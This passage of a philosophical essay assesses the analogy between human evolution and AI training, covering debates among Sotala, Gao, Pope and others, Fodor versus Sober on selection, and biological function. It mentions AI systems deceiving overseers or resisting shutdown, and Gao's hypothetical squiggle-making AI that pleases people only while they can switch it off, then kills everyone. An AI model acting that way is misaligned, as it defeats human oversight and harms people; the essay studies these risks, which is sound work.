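After the substitution, the first premise is that variants which built these desires spread because the desires led to reproduction. The second is that variants with equal effects on reproduction spread equally well, whatever desires produced those effects. The third is unchanged, since it didn't refer to a goal. The fourth becomes the familiar fact that two goals with identical results in training receive identical updates. The substitution also makes the argument clearer. People have a taste for sugar because it was simple to build and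 had the right effects on reproduction. If evolution had wanted reproduction, it would be puzzling that it gave people this taste instead of a desire to reproduce.

The critical factors are therefore that changes persist because of their effects, that different desires can have the same effects, and that conditions later change. Selection does not need to have a goal. Developers' control over training could be critical, but only if they use it, since a developer who badly wants a trustworthy model but never tests it is no better placed than natural selection.

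The mechanism can also be stated without mentioning evolution. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argued roughly that adjusting a system with a great many parts until its loss is low does not determine how it achieves the low loss, so we cannot say much about its behaviour in new conditions without studying it further. The commenter treats evolution as one piece of evidence for that general argument, and perhaps the main example of it.

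### The principal version

In law and economics, a principal is someone on whose behalf another person acts, as a client is to a lawyer. Some ways of telling the story cast evolution as humanity's principal:

1. Evolution made humans for a purpose of its own, which was reproduction.
2. Humans turned against that purpose, for instance by inventing contraception.
3. Developers are making AI systems for purposes of their own.
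4. So AI systems may turn against their developers.

This version fails under the substitution. The first premise becomes a true statement about which variants spread, but it no longer describes a principal with a purpose, so the humans in the second premise have no one to turn against. A couple who use contraception may have fewer descendants than they could have had, but they aren't defying anyone. The third premise is still true, and the conclusion may be too, but human evolution is no longer an example of it. In Bartha's terms, the goal is therefore a critical factor in this version.

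The wording of the debate makes it easy to slip into this version. Yudkowsky writes that humans "broke alignment" with fitness. Soares writes that humans will "fight you" if you try to take away their enjoyment of good food and tell them to calculate their fitness instead. Nobody ever told our ancestors to do this, though people may well react that way if told. Another writer explicitly compares an animal's genes to humanity and its brain to a superintelligent AI. But genes cannot notice that a brain has stopped promoting their replication, so they cannot object or try to regain control.

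Without this version, evidence that an AI system might deceive its overseers or resist being switched off has to come from somewhere other than human evolution, which had no overseer and so offers no example of an agent outwitting one. The standard argument doesn't need this version. It depends on AI systems acquiring unintended goals, which the mechanism version covers, and on a highly capable system with such goals being dangerous. The goals are unintended by the developers, who do have purposes, so natural selection doesn't need to have any.

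### The prediction version

Many proponents want more than a possibility. They think the human case gives us reason to expect serious misalignment:

1. Evolution wanted humans to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans ended up wanting things far removed from fitness.
3. Natural selection is the one process known to have created general intelligence.
4. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that produced the gap.
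5. So AI systems made by gradient descent will probably end up wanting things far removed from what they were trained for.

*Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a discussion on LessWrong, opens with a short statement of this argument, whose conclusion is that alignment does not happen by default.

The first premise still holds after the substitution, as it did in the possibility version. The second and fourth premises are the problem, because a prediction of large misalignment depends on how large the human gap is and on whether its causes are also present in training. Soares distinguishes the size of the gap from its existence. He calls it a stronger and more controversial claim that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only in the way that humans value fitness.

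In the discussion of his 2023 essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala drew a similar distinction between two forms of the argument. In the weak form, which he accepts, people still do things that once increased fitness, although the effects on fitness are now very different. What the process "intended" makes no difference once the behaviour exists. So if we train an AI to pursue a goal in one context, we have no particular reason to expect it to keep pursuing that goal when the context changes enough. In the strong form, humans now do things "completely divorced" from what evolution optimized them for, which gives us strong reason to expect that a trained AI will depart from its goal until its behaviour is practically unrecognizable.

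Sotala argued that the strong form works only if evolution consistently and predominantly optimizes for a single coherent thing. If selection instead favours one trait after another, the mixture of things that modern people want could simply reflect that history, and people need not have veered away from anything. He also suspected that the argument relies on a misleading comparison. Our ancestors could not have had fitness as their only goal, because they were not intelligent enough to use it. Proponents take this as a warning about AI, although developers could train an AI towards one explicit goal from the beginning.

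Gao answered that the weak form is the only argument anyone needs, even for a sharp left turn. He placed human drives along a spectrum from blinking and breathing, where the drive can hardly be distinguished from the behaviour, to curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, which barely specify what to do, so people have to work out how to satisfy them. When important facts about the world change, the same abstract drive can suddenly lead to completely different actions. For nearly all of history, nobody could eradicate a disease. Then people learned to manufacture vaccines, set up international organisations and wiped out smallpox. They were acting on ancient drives, though an outside observer might think that humans had suddenly acquired a drive to eradicate diseases.

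Gao's parallel example in AI is a system that wants to make tiny metal squiggles. It makes people happy as long as they can switch it off for displeasing them. Once they can't, it kills everyone and makes squiggles. The desire for squiggles was there from the start and explains both kinds of behaviour. Gao argued that this depends only on whether the system has abstract drives, of which there could be several, and not on whether the training process had one goal or kept changing its goal.

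Sotala agreed that Gao's argument did not require a single target, but he thought it differed from the arguments he had criticised, in which Yudkowsky and Soares start from the claim that humans were optimized for fitness. He also doubted that the smallpox case was alarming. He wrote that people in the distant past might well cheer if you told them about a group who used powerful magic to destroy diseases for ever. We can still read *Gilgamesh* and Homer and understand what moves the characters. Sotala thought that if an AI extended its drives to new situations in the way humans have, we would generally still be happy with the result.

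Sotala and Gao judge humans by different standards. Sotala compares modern people with their ancestors and finds the same underlying drives, while Gao looks at how well those drives still serve reproduction. Lasting drives are reassuring only if they were the right ones to begin with. The squiggle-maker is a problem because it never abandons its original drive. Sotala's examples are therefore reassuring about an AI that has already learned to care about the right things, but they don't show how likely training is to produce one.

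Sotala is right that the strong form of the argument needs a fixed standard, because otherwise nobody could say how far humans have moved. But reproductive success is such a standard, even if it is nobody's goal. A fixed standard is still not enough to justify the prediction. People who agree that fitness is the right measure disagree about whether falling birth rates or the widespread desire for children is better evidence, and they have only one lineage to study.

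His suspicion of a bait and switch is a stronger objection to the prediction. Yudkowsky himself says humans acquired proxies partly because no ancestral brain could have used the concept of fitness. That makes the missing concept a critical factor, and an AI system that has learned from human writing may understand what its developers want before they start training it to behave well. Yudkowsky would reply that a system can understand an objective without adopting it, and that training on an exact loss does not make that loss the system's goal. The maze agent that learned to seek red things shows that training can produce a different goal from the intended one. Evidence about humans and apes cannot settle how often this happens in AI systems that do understand the objective.

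### Direct evidence or an aid to thought?

Some defenders of the analogy avoid these difficulties by using it more modestly. In one LessWrong discussion, a critic objected that evolution grows only the "hyperparameters" of minds (in AI, the settings that developers fix before training begins), not the minds themselves. A defender called this a nitpick and distinguished two uses of the analogy. The first is to infer directly that because humans are misaligned with evolution, AI systems will be misaligned with their objectives. The defender agreed that this inference is weak on its own. The second is to help people notice features of AI training that could produce unwanted goals. The defender guessed that most people, including Soares, have the second use in mind.

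The critic replied that the objection was extremely relevant, because lessons carry over from evolution to AI only if the two processes share enough causal structure. Without shared mechanisms, the critic wrote, people are playing "reference class tennis", in which each side picks whichever group of past cases suits it, and evolution and training end up in the same group only because someone decided to call both optimization. The defender denied relying on any such group, and said that once the comparison has drawn attention to the relevant features of training, "you can stop thinking about evolution and just think directly about AI".

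The critic's demand is close to Hesse's causal condition, and it is the right demand to make of an analogy used for prediction. Some analogies do support precise predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes engineers who work out the stresses in a planned structure by running water through pipes, which is possible because the same equations govern both. Nobody has comparable equations that cover both human evolution and the training of a language model. An analogy used as an aid to thought can meet a weaker standard, because its user still has to check each suggestion against what is known about AI.

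peralice does not allow even this use. In *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, the complaint is that defenders want to have it both ways: they offer the analogy as an accurate guide to AI training, and when someone points out an inaccuracy, they call it an evocative metaphor. If the analogy does not hold well enough to prove the stronger conclusion, then people who learn about AI from it will only think they understand AI. This is too harsh on an analogy that someone uses to find questions. The comparison between the Earth and Mars told researchers what to look for long before anyone knew the answers. But it is a fair complaint about a speaker who lets an audience believe that evolution has shown what AI will do.

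peralice also thinks the analogy has been overtaken by better evidence. Most wars have caused fewer than a million casualties, which is a reasonable starting point for a guess about the next war. It would be absurd to use it to estimate the casualties of the war between Russia and Ukraine, where direct evidence about that war is available. In 2005, peralice suggests, a broad comparison with evolution may have been a reasonable part of anyone's best guess about AI. Researchers can now observe how trained models behave in unfamiliar conditions. This weakens the prediction version in particular, since its third premise treats human evolution as the only case worth consulting.

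### Pope's objection to the causal structure

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) makes the most detailed case against the analogy's causal structure, starting with capabilities. In most animal species, what an individual learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes pass to the next generation. If a brain makes two small learning updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years (about 630 million seconds), each brain makes more than 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes one step. Human culture allowed some of that learning to survive. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 did, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

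Pope thinks this explains the sudden growth of human abilities, and that the same cause will not produce a leap in AI. Developers use most of their computing power on a single large training run, rather than repeatedly running a learner for a billion steps, deleting it and starting again with a slightly different design. He writes that AI could still leap abruptly, for example if AI systems speed up AI research, but that leap would have different causes, and the human one would be little evidence about it.

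Pope makes a related argument about values. Every human brain learns throughout life, from rewards and from errors in predicting its own sensations. He therefore regards ancient and modern people as different training runs, rather than as one system that was trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one. Nobody would be surprised if two copies of a model trained on different data behaved differently. peralice adds that a genome could not guarantee that every adult would have a particular abstract goal, whatever the environment. On this view, evolution's failure to produce fitness-maximisers suggests only that developers would fail to instil a goal if they chose a model's architecture and settings and left the rest to chance.

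This objection is a bigger problem for the mechanism version than the substitution was, because it challenges the claim that the same trained system met new conditions. It applies best to values that people learn. A liking for sweetness is present very early in life, and people have brought much the same taste to both wild fruit and ice cream. People who were already adults when modern contraceptives arrived also brought their existing desires into new conditions. The objection doesn't affect the possibility version, since selection on fitness still produced creatures that don't pursue fitness, even if a lifetime of learning came in between.

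Pope uses an imaginary company, EVO-Inc., to show how little people can learn from a failed case. Its cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run the company use armed landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers can avoid the problem by not using landmines, and they should not conclude that cars generally tend to explode.

One critic, in a long reply, thought Pope had gone much too far. If a company like that had come to dominate the market, the critic argued, we would have learned something about whether companies can be trusted to avoid obvious dangers. The critic also asked readers to imagine that civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and that people consciously pursued their genetic fitness. Everyone would find that history reassuring about AI, the critic argued, so what actually happened must count as evidence in the other direction.

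Pope answered in terms of probability. Let G be the hypothesis that some general feature of optimization causes sharp left turns, and let H be the human one. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of G once we know that H occurred:

P(G | H) = P(H | G) × P(G) / [P(H | G) × P(G) + P(H | not G) × P(not G)]

Suppose G starts with a probability of 0.2 and would make the human leap certain. If the leap had only a 5% chance without G, then learning that it happened raises the probability of G to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.04), or about 0.83. Pope believes that the start of cultural transmission made the leap almost certain whether or not G is true. If the chance without G was 95%, the probability of G rises only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.76), or about 0.21.

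The reply is therefore right that the human case counts as some evidence, unless the leap was certain to happen, and Pope is right that it may count for very little. How much it counts depends on how well the peculiarities of evolution explain the human leap. Critics have questioned Pope's explanation. One noted that animals have many ways of passing things on without genes, such as teaching their young or, in the case of beavers, leaving them a dam, so it would be surprising if evolution had left so large an advantage unused. A commenter on Pope's essay asked why there was a second leap after the rise of farming, when cultural transmission was already well established.

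No argument in this exchange depends on whether evolution has a goal. Pope's objections about lost learning and separate training runs would be just as strong if evolution were a mind that wanted human fitness but could act only through genes. He describes human values as almost totally misaligned with inclusive genetic fitness, so he accepts that humans had something to depart from. The clowns who stand in for evolution in his car story have minds, and this doesn't weaken his argument. Some people try to rescue the analogy by replacing evolution with programmers, which would supply the missing goal. Pope rejects that version too, because the causes at work are still too different.

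## Can a process without a mind select for one thing rather than another?

Even the versions of the evolution analogy that don't need natural selection to have a goal assume that some variants spread among human ancestors because of their effect on reproduction, while other features merely came along with them. In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that natural selection cannot favour one trait over another that always accompanies it, because only a mind or a law of nature could do that. Both were atheists who accepted common descent, so they were not arguing for a creator. If they were right, nobody could say what selection had favoured in humans, and even these versions of the analogy would have no standard for judging human desires.

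### Hearts that pump and thump

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, imagines a population in which some animals have hearts and others do not. Every animal that pumps blood also thumps, and the rest do neither. Some generations later, all the animals have hearts.

Pumping blood and making a thumping noise have both spread, so there has been selection of both traits, which means only that animals with each trait were fitter on average than animals without it. Most biologists would add that there was selection for pumping blood but not for thumping. Selection for a trait occurs when the trait spreads because having it causes greater reproductive success, and the noise did not cause greater reproductive success.

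Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reject this addition. Sober reconstructs their argument roughly as follows.

1. If there is selection for pumping but not for thumping, then certain claims about what would have happened must be true. For example, if the two traits had come apart, pumping would have spread and thumping would not.
2. If such claims are true, then either natural selection is an agent with intentions or there are laws about which traits selection favours.
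3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no laws about which traits selection favours.
5. So it is false that there is selection for pumping but not for thumping.

Fodor's earlier paper *Against Darwinism* explains how a mind makes it possible to select for one thing rather than another. A grandmother breeds zinnias to sell at market, and the zinnias that fetch the best prices happen to have the most elaborate roots. She is selecting for price and may not know about the roots. If zinnias with short roots began to sell better, she would breed those. Her intention therefore determines which zinnias she would breed if the best-selling ones no longer had the most elaborate roots, and natural selection has no intention that could do the same.

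A law could also settle which trait is selected for. If large animals always outcompeted small ones, we would know the result even of contests that never took place. But Fodor doubts that any such law exists, because the value of a trait depends on its surroundings. Green skin is useful for hiding on a green background, unless it also hides the animal from potential mates. Being big can make it hard to flee, but being small may be no better if the predators are big.

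### Experiments and sex ratios

Sober accepts that natural selection has no mind, and that the distinction depends on what would happen if one trait occurred without the other, but he rejects the rest of the argument. On his definition, there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having that trait causes organisms there to reproduce more successfully. The difference between the heart's pumping and its thumping is then an ordinary difference between a cause and something that accompanies it. Similarly, a fire's heat boils a kettle and the light that comes with it does not, even if nobody lit the fire.

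Experiments can show which of two things that occur together causes an effect. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini agree that someone who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can find out which is responsible by trying each without the other. Sober replies that biologists do the same with living things. For example, they could muffle a heart's sound while letting it pump, or stop it from pumping while keeping the sound, and see how the animal fares.

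Geneticists can also disable, or "knock out", one or both of two genes that always occur together in the wild. Suppose that normal mice raise ten pups each, mice without gene A raise four, mice without gene B raise ten, and mice without either raise four. Then gene A increases the number of pups a mouse raises, and gene B has no effect on it. The experimenters have minds, but gene A already had this effect in wild mice before they tested it.

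Sober answers the claim that there are no laws with a model that the geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have as many young between them as the females do. Suppose that 60 males and 40 females produce 120 young. The average male has 120 / 60 = 2 young, and the average female has 120 / 40 = 3. A parent with four daughters can expect 12 grandchildren, while a parent with four sons can expect eight. Whenever males are in the majority, there is selection for producing daughters, provided that animals mate at random and that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise.

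Fisher's model also covers populations that never existed. If there had been 40 males and 60 females, parents of sons would have had the advantage. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini thought that only a mind or a law could support a claim about what would have happened, and Fisher's model involves no mind. Sober regards the model as a mathematical truth, so some philosophers would refuse to call it a law. He thinks Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's argument fails either way. If mathematical truths can be laws, there are laws about selection. If they cannot, something other than a mind or a law can support such claims.

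The two sides also disagree about whether selection depends too much on context to have laws. Sober points out that the gravitational force on the Earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else, yet there is a law of gravity. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answer that this law involves only masses and distances, whereas a law of selection would have to cover every kind of creature and every kind of environment.

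They are right that no simple formula specifies which traits will succeed everywhere. But Sober had already argued in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008) that biologists do not need one. Biologists have separate models for sex ratios, altruism and other traits, and each describes circumstances sufficient for a particular kind of selection. The evolution analogy requires less than this, only that particular traits of human ancestors had particular effects on reproduction.

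### The sorting toy

Sober illustrates his distinction with a toy. Several discs divide a container into levels. The top disc has large holes, and each disc below it has smaller ones. The container holds large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls. Shaking it leaves the red balls at the top, the yellow balls in the middle and the green balls at the bottom.

All the balls at the bottom are green, so there has been selection of green balls. But they reached the bottom because they are small. A small red ball would also have fallen through, and a large green one would have stayed at the top. There is therefore selection for size but not for colour, even though the toy has no mind and the small balls are exactly the green ones.

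In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor considered a similar case, in which a filter with round holes sorts a batch of pebbles and all the round ones are red. He conceded that the filter sorts by shape rather than color, and he thought its structure was enough to explain this, without any general law of selection. Sober replied that if a filter's structure can determine which trait it selects for, so can the mechanisms at work in nature. Birds that hunt by sight, for example, catch the moths that stand out against the bark.

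In their book, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that what a sieve selects for depends on its user. A cook who sieves flour wants the smallest particles, and a prospector who pans for gold wants the largest objects. Sober agrees that a user of his toy can decide whether balls win by reaching the bottom or by staying at the top, but neither decision would make the toy sort by colour.

Natural selection also doesn't need anyone to decide its direction. An animal that dies before it can reproduce leaves no offspring to inherit its traits. Reproduction can therefore be the criterion for selection without being anyone's aim, which is what the modest versions of the analogy assume.

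### What Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say in reply

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini thought their critics had misread them. In a reply written for the paperback edition of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, they accept that there is a fact about which of two linked traits causes reproductive success, and that scientists can often discover it. They call the opposite view "preposterous". They object instead that the theory of natural selection does not explain how selection itself could distinguish the trait that causes success from the one linked to it. A scientist can run an experiment, take the system apart or ask whoever built it, but natural selection can respond only to correlations between traits and fitness, and a heart's pumping and thumping are equally well correlated with fitness.

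They also argue that Sober's definition makes the theory empty. Biologists explain why animals have hearts by saying that there was selection for them. If this just means that hearts cause reproductive success, the explanation only restates what it is supposed to explain, like saying that John is unmarried because he is a bachelor.

The effect of hearts on reproduction in one generation helps explain how common hearts are in later generations. These are separate facts, so the explanation is not empty. A trait could even help its bearers reproduce without becoming more common, for instance if their offspring did not inherit it.

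The complaint about correlations is partly right. As long as every heart that pumps also thumps, the two traits must spread together. But one of them can still be the sole cause of that spread, just as size alone determines the result in the toy. Natural selection can also separate the traits when a variant appears that has one without the other. An animal with a silent heart that pumped would do as well as its neighbours, and an animal with a thumping heart that did not pump would die. Mutation occasionally produces such variants by accident, as an experimenter would on purpose. Until it does, a useless trait can spread along with a useful one. Biologists have long studied such cases, and call it hitchhiking when a neutral or harmful gene spreads because it sits close to a useful one on a chromosome.

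Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini think domestic animals support their view. Breeders who wanted better wool or more milk also got curly tails, floppy ears and piebald coats. They write that we know the breeders were not selecting for these extras because we can ask them or make an educated guess. But a breeder can only tell us what she wanted, and her choices may have depended on something else. Suppose she wants gentle dogs but unwittingly picks the ones with floppy ears. Then there is selection for floppy ears in Sober's sense, whatever she says. To find this out, we would have to offer her a gentle dog with pointed ears and see whether she bred from it.

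A process without a mind can therefore select for one thing rather than another, in the causal sense that the analogy requires. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini concede that there are facts about what causes reproductive success, and that concession is nearly enough to establish this.

### Selection for a sweet tooth and selection for fitness

On Sober's definition, there was selection for liking sugar, provided that the liking did help our ancestors to raise more children.

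It is doubtful whether there can be selection for fitness itself. If fitness is the number of an animal's surviving offspring, selection for fitness would mean that an animal had many offspring because it had many offspring, and nothing causes itself. If fitness is instead an ability to survive and reproduce, it could be said to cause the offspring. But an animal has this ability only because of its eyesight, digestion and other traits in a particular environment, so the ability is not a separate trait that could be selected for instead of a taste for sugar.

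This concedes much to critics such as Sotala, who holds that fitness is a measure of selection and not its target. The sentence "evolution selected humans for fitness" is misleading if it implies that evolution selected for fitness in the same way as it selected for a taste for sugar. More accurately, evolution selected for many traits because of their effects on fitness.

The analogy is compatible with this correction, because fitness was still the criterion that determined which traits spread. Training has the same structure, since a low loss is a result of a model's particular habits and abilities, not a component of the model.

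A desire for fitness is a trait, so there would have been selection for it if some ancestors had wanted as many descendants as possible and had left more as a result. But if Yudkowsky is right that no ancestral brain had the concept of fitness, there was no such desire for selection to act on. This lack of variation would have prevented selection for wanting fitness even if evolution had been a mind that cared only about fitness.

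### Two rules with the same results

Having a goal would also make no difference to a process that responds only to results, as long as the proxy and the criterion give the same results. Fodor came close to this point in *Against Darwinism*, writing that "outcomes always underdetermine intentions". He compared selection with reinforcement, which can affect a mental state only through the behaviour that the state produces.

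Suppose a developer wants a model that triples any number and trains it on the inputs 1, 2 and 3. The model might learn either of these rules:

Rule A: output = 3x

Rule B: output = 3x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

| Input | Correct answer | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 (training) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 (training) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 (new) | 12 | 12 | 18 |

The extra term in rule B is zero for every training input, so both rules have zero loss and gradient descent has nothing to correct in either. For the input 4, the extra term is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, so rule B gives the wrong answer. The developer wanted tripling, but training used only the three answers. A developer who wanted rule B could have supplied the same examples, and the same training run would have produced the same model.

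Fodor's grandmother is in a similar position. Her intention may settle what she is selecting for, in his sense. But as long as the zinnias that fetch the best prices also have the best roots, she will collect seeds from the same plants that a neighbour breeding for roots would choose.

A goal can help by leading someone to run an extra test. The developer could add the input 4, on which rule B has a squared error of (18 − 12)² = 36, to the training data, or could examine the model's workings. The grandmother could look for a zinnia with short roots that still sells well. Natural selection cannot arrange such a test, although a change in the environment may happen to supply one.

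Two rules that produce equal results aren't necessarily equally likely to emerge from training. Rule A is simpler, and a training method may tend to find simple rules. When the criterion doesn't distinguish between two rules, which one emerges depends on how the process generates them.

### Functions that nobody intended

Philosophers have also used selection to explain how a part of an organism can succeed or fail at something when nobody designed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) traces the idea to Larry Wright, who proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

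- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a result of X's being there.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and their blood circulates because they have hearts, so pumping blood is the heart's function. Noses hold up glasses, but people do not have noses for that reason, so holding up glasses is only a lucky use of them.

Critics such as Christopher Boorse objected that Wright's definition covers too much. If a gas leak knocks out everyone who comes to repair it, the leak persists because it releases gas, but releasing gas does not seem to be its function.

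Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by tying biological functions to natural selection. On their view, called the selected-effect theory, a trait's function is roughly the effect it was selected for in the organism's ancestors.

One objection is that the physician William Harvey described the function of the heart in 1616, long before anyone knew about natural selection. Millikan replies in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that her account is something like a theoretical definition, which need not match what people have in mind when they use the word "function". Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* instead defends conceptual analysis but limits it to the concepts of the relevant scientists.

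On the selected-effect theory, a body part can fall short of a standard even though nobody ever intended it to do anything. A heart with a hole in its inner wall, for example, may not circulate enough blood to keep a person alive. The philosopher Robert Cummins identifies functions with what parts contribute to a system's capacities, so on his view such a heart lacks the function of circulating blood. On the selected-effect theory, the heart has that function because of what ancestral hearts did, and it is failing to perform it.

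In 2022, Joshua Christie and colleagues argued that the theory ignores how complicated selection often is, as when it is frequency-dependent in Sotala's toxin-producing bacteria. Samir Okasha replied that the problem is less serious if populations usually settle into a stable balance. Justin Garson replied that a recent or partial contribution to fitness is often enough to identify a function.

*Rethinking Functions* defends a rival view, on which functions are regular contributions to an organism's own biological goals, such as survival and reproduction. This view brings goals back, but they belong to organisms, not to natural selection. If it is correct, the analogy loses one convenient account of function but can still use the facts about which traits spread and why, because those facts do not depend on how philosophers define "function".

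### Is a sex drive broken if its owner uses contraception?

A trait can stop having its usual effect without being faulty. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, defines mismatch as a change in the environment that stops traits from producing the effects they were selected for, or makes them worse at producing them. In one of his examples, pale peppered moths in polluted woods developed just as before, but their colour no longer hid them.

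Mismatch can also involve damage, as in Cofnas's example of thalidomide, a drug that can prevent a child's arms and hands from developing properly in the womb. Those arms cannot grasp well in any surroundings, whereas a pale moth would be well hidden again if it landed on a clean tree.

Contraception resembles the case of the moths. Cofnas describes reproduction in many animals as a chain of behaviour in which courtship leads to mating, mating produces eggs or young, and the young prompt parental care. Contraception interrupts the chain after mating. A person who uses it may feel the same desire as an ancestor did, for the same sort of partner, and the desire may still lead to sex. Without contraception, it could also lead to a child.

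The sex drive of someone using contraception is not malfunctioning, whether its function is to bring about sex or children. If its function is to bring about sex, it performs that function well, and the mismatch concerns only the later steps toward having children. If its function is to bring about children, it doesn't achieve that result, but the obstacle is a pill or a condom rather than a defect in the drive. By contrast, a disease that removed someone's sexual desire would plausibly be a malfunction, even in an environment exactly like the ancestral one. *A Domino Theory of Disease* draws a similar line in medicine between dysfunctions and environmental mismatches.

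Calling the human case a mismatch does not imply that anything bad has happened. Some philosophers include harm in the definition, but Cofnas does not. Mice living where there are no cats have no use for their ability to escape them, and they are better off. People who use contraception may likewise be healthier and happier with fewer children than they could have had. Whether a mismatch is harmful depends on whose interests we consider.

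Organisms can also create the new conditions themselves, whereas the moths' soot came from outside. People invented contraceptives, and Cofnas gives the example of the suburban lawn. On one theory, humans evolved to like green, open country with scattered trees because such places were safe. Suburban homeowners now use herbicides to create an exaggerated version of that landscape, and studies have linked at least one of these herbicides to poorer sperm and more miscarriages. The taste for green landscapes still works as it used to, but it has led people to make surroundings that may reduce their fitness.

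The same reasoning can extend to a trained model, although a model has no ancestors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes attempts by Garson and others to extend the selected-effect theory to features an organism acquires during its lifetime and keeps because of their effects. If Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent still steers towards red when the doors are blue, it is working normally by the standard of its training history, and a search for damaged parts would find none. Its designers can still say it has failed, because they wanted it to reach doors.

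## Is it enough that selection acts as if it had a goal?

Someone playing chess against a computer may expect it to protect its queen because it wants to win, without believing that it has feelings about winning. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. It means treating a thing as a rational agent, working out what such an agent would believe and want in its position, and predicting that it will do whatever best serves those wants. The player could instead predict the move from the state of the computer's circuits, which Dennett called the physical stance, or from what its programmers built it to do, which he called the design stance.

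Dennett thought the intentional stance worth taking when it predicts behaviour that would otherwise be hard to predict. We can predict a chess computer's move far faster by asking what a good player would do than by tracing every current in the machine. But saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground adds nothing to the law of gravity. An as-if goal is one we attribute to something to describe or predict it, without making any claim about a mind.

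Defenders of the evolution analogy could agree that natural selection has no mind and still say that it acts as if it wanted fitness. This helps them only if treating selection as having that goal leads to good predictions, and if the goal is definite enough to judge humans by.

### Organisms as agents and selection as an agent

Biologists often talk about living things as if they had goals. A cactus has no beliefs, but a biologist may describe it as an agent trying to survive, with spines as its strategy against animals that would eat it. Philosophers call this agential thinking, and the philosopher Samir Okasha examined it in a 2018 book. In a review also titled *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Robert Wilson explains that Okasha distinguishes two types. Type 1 treats the products of natural selection, such as the cactus, as agents, while Type 2 treats natural selection itself as an agent.

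Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* contains an example of type 2. His imagined "Evolution Fairy" would want women past menopause to look after their grandchildren until they were so ill that they used up more than they contributed, and then to kill themselves. An agent that wanted fitness and could design human motives freely would have produced such women. Real grandmothers do not behave like this, so treating selection as if it were such an agent leads to a bad prediction here. Yudkowsky adds that natural selection depends on actual consequences, whereas a person can reason about them beforehand.

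The evolution analogy uses both forms. "Evolution selected humans for fitness" treats selection as if it had an aim. "Humans do not pursue fitness" means that we can no longer predict what people do by treating them as agents with that aim. A biologist who assumed that an ancestral forager was trying to maximise her fitness would have predicted much of her behaviour correctly, such as eating when food was available and protecting her children. The same assumption about a modern city-dweller would predict that she has as many children as she can raise, which is often wrong. The two quoted claims rest on different evidence, and either could be true without the other.

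Okasha defends treating organisms as agents, arguing that it can reflect real biological facts: organisms direct their behaviour towards ends, adjust it to their surroundings, and have traits that evolved because they increased fitness. He adds a condition he calls unity of purpose, which holds when an organism's traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, its own fitness. This condition fails in some flowering plants, where genes in the mitochondria stop the plant from making pollen. Plants usually pass on mitochondria through seeds and not pollen, so these genes can benefit when a plant puts its resources into seeds. Stopping pollen production therefore makes sense as an as-if goal of the genes, but not of the plant.

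Wilson thinks this condition is less clear than it looks. People have conflicting motives, yet we still regard them as agents, so unity of purpose must be a matter of degree. One could even describe the plant as an agent that tolerates some conflict with its mitochondria. If so, the facts do not always determine which thing to treat as the agent.

Okasha has more serious doubts about treating natural selection as an agent, which he thinks often leads to confusion. Other philosophers disagree about how dangerous agential thinking is in general. According to *Agential thinking* (Veit 2021), Peter Godfrey-Smith called it "something of a trap" because people who start thinking about little agents with agendas find it hard to stop. Dennett replied that he had expected many bad examples in Godfrey-Smith's book and had found none. A good candidate for such an example from population genetics, the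 mathematical study of how gene frequencies change, is the belief that natural selection always makes a population fitter.

### A population that selection makes worse off

Suppose animals meet in pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Each animal has a single parent and behaves as its parent did. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves 5 and the cooperator leaves none. Two defectors leave 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each animal does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

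If 90% of the animals cooperate and pairs form at random, the average numbers of offspring are:

cooperators: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

defectors: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6

all animals: 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89

Cooperators make up 0.9 × 2.7 / 2.89, or about 84%, of the next generation. Both kinds of animal do worse than before because they meet fewer cooperators, and the average falls to about 2.82. The decline continues in every later generation.

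| Generation | Share who cooperate | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 84% | 2.52 | 4.36 | 2.82 |
| 3 | 75% | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.69 |
| 5 | 48% | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 8 | 5% | 0.16 | 1.21 | 1.16 |

When the share of cooperators is x, average fitness is 1 + 3x − x², which falls whenever x falls. It heads towards its minimum of 1. Natural selection alone causes this decline, since the example includes no bad weather or harmful mutations. An agent that wanted high average fitness would have got rid of the defectors and raised the average to 3.

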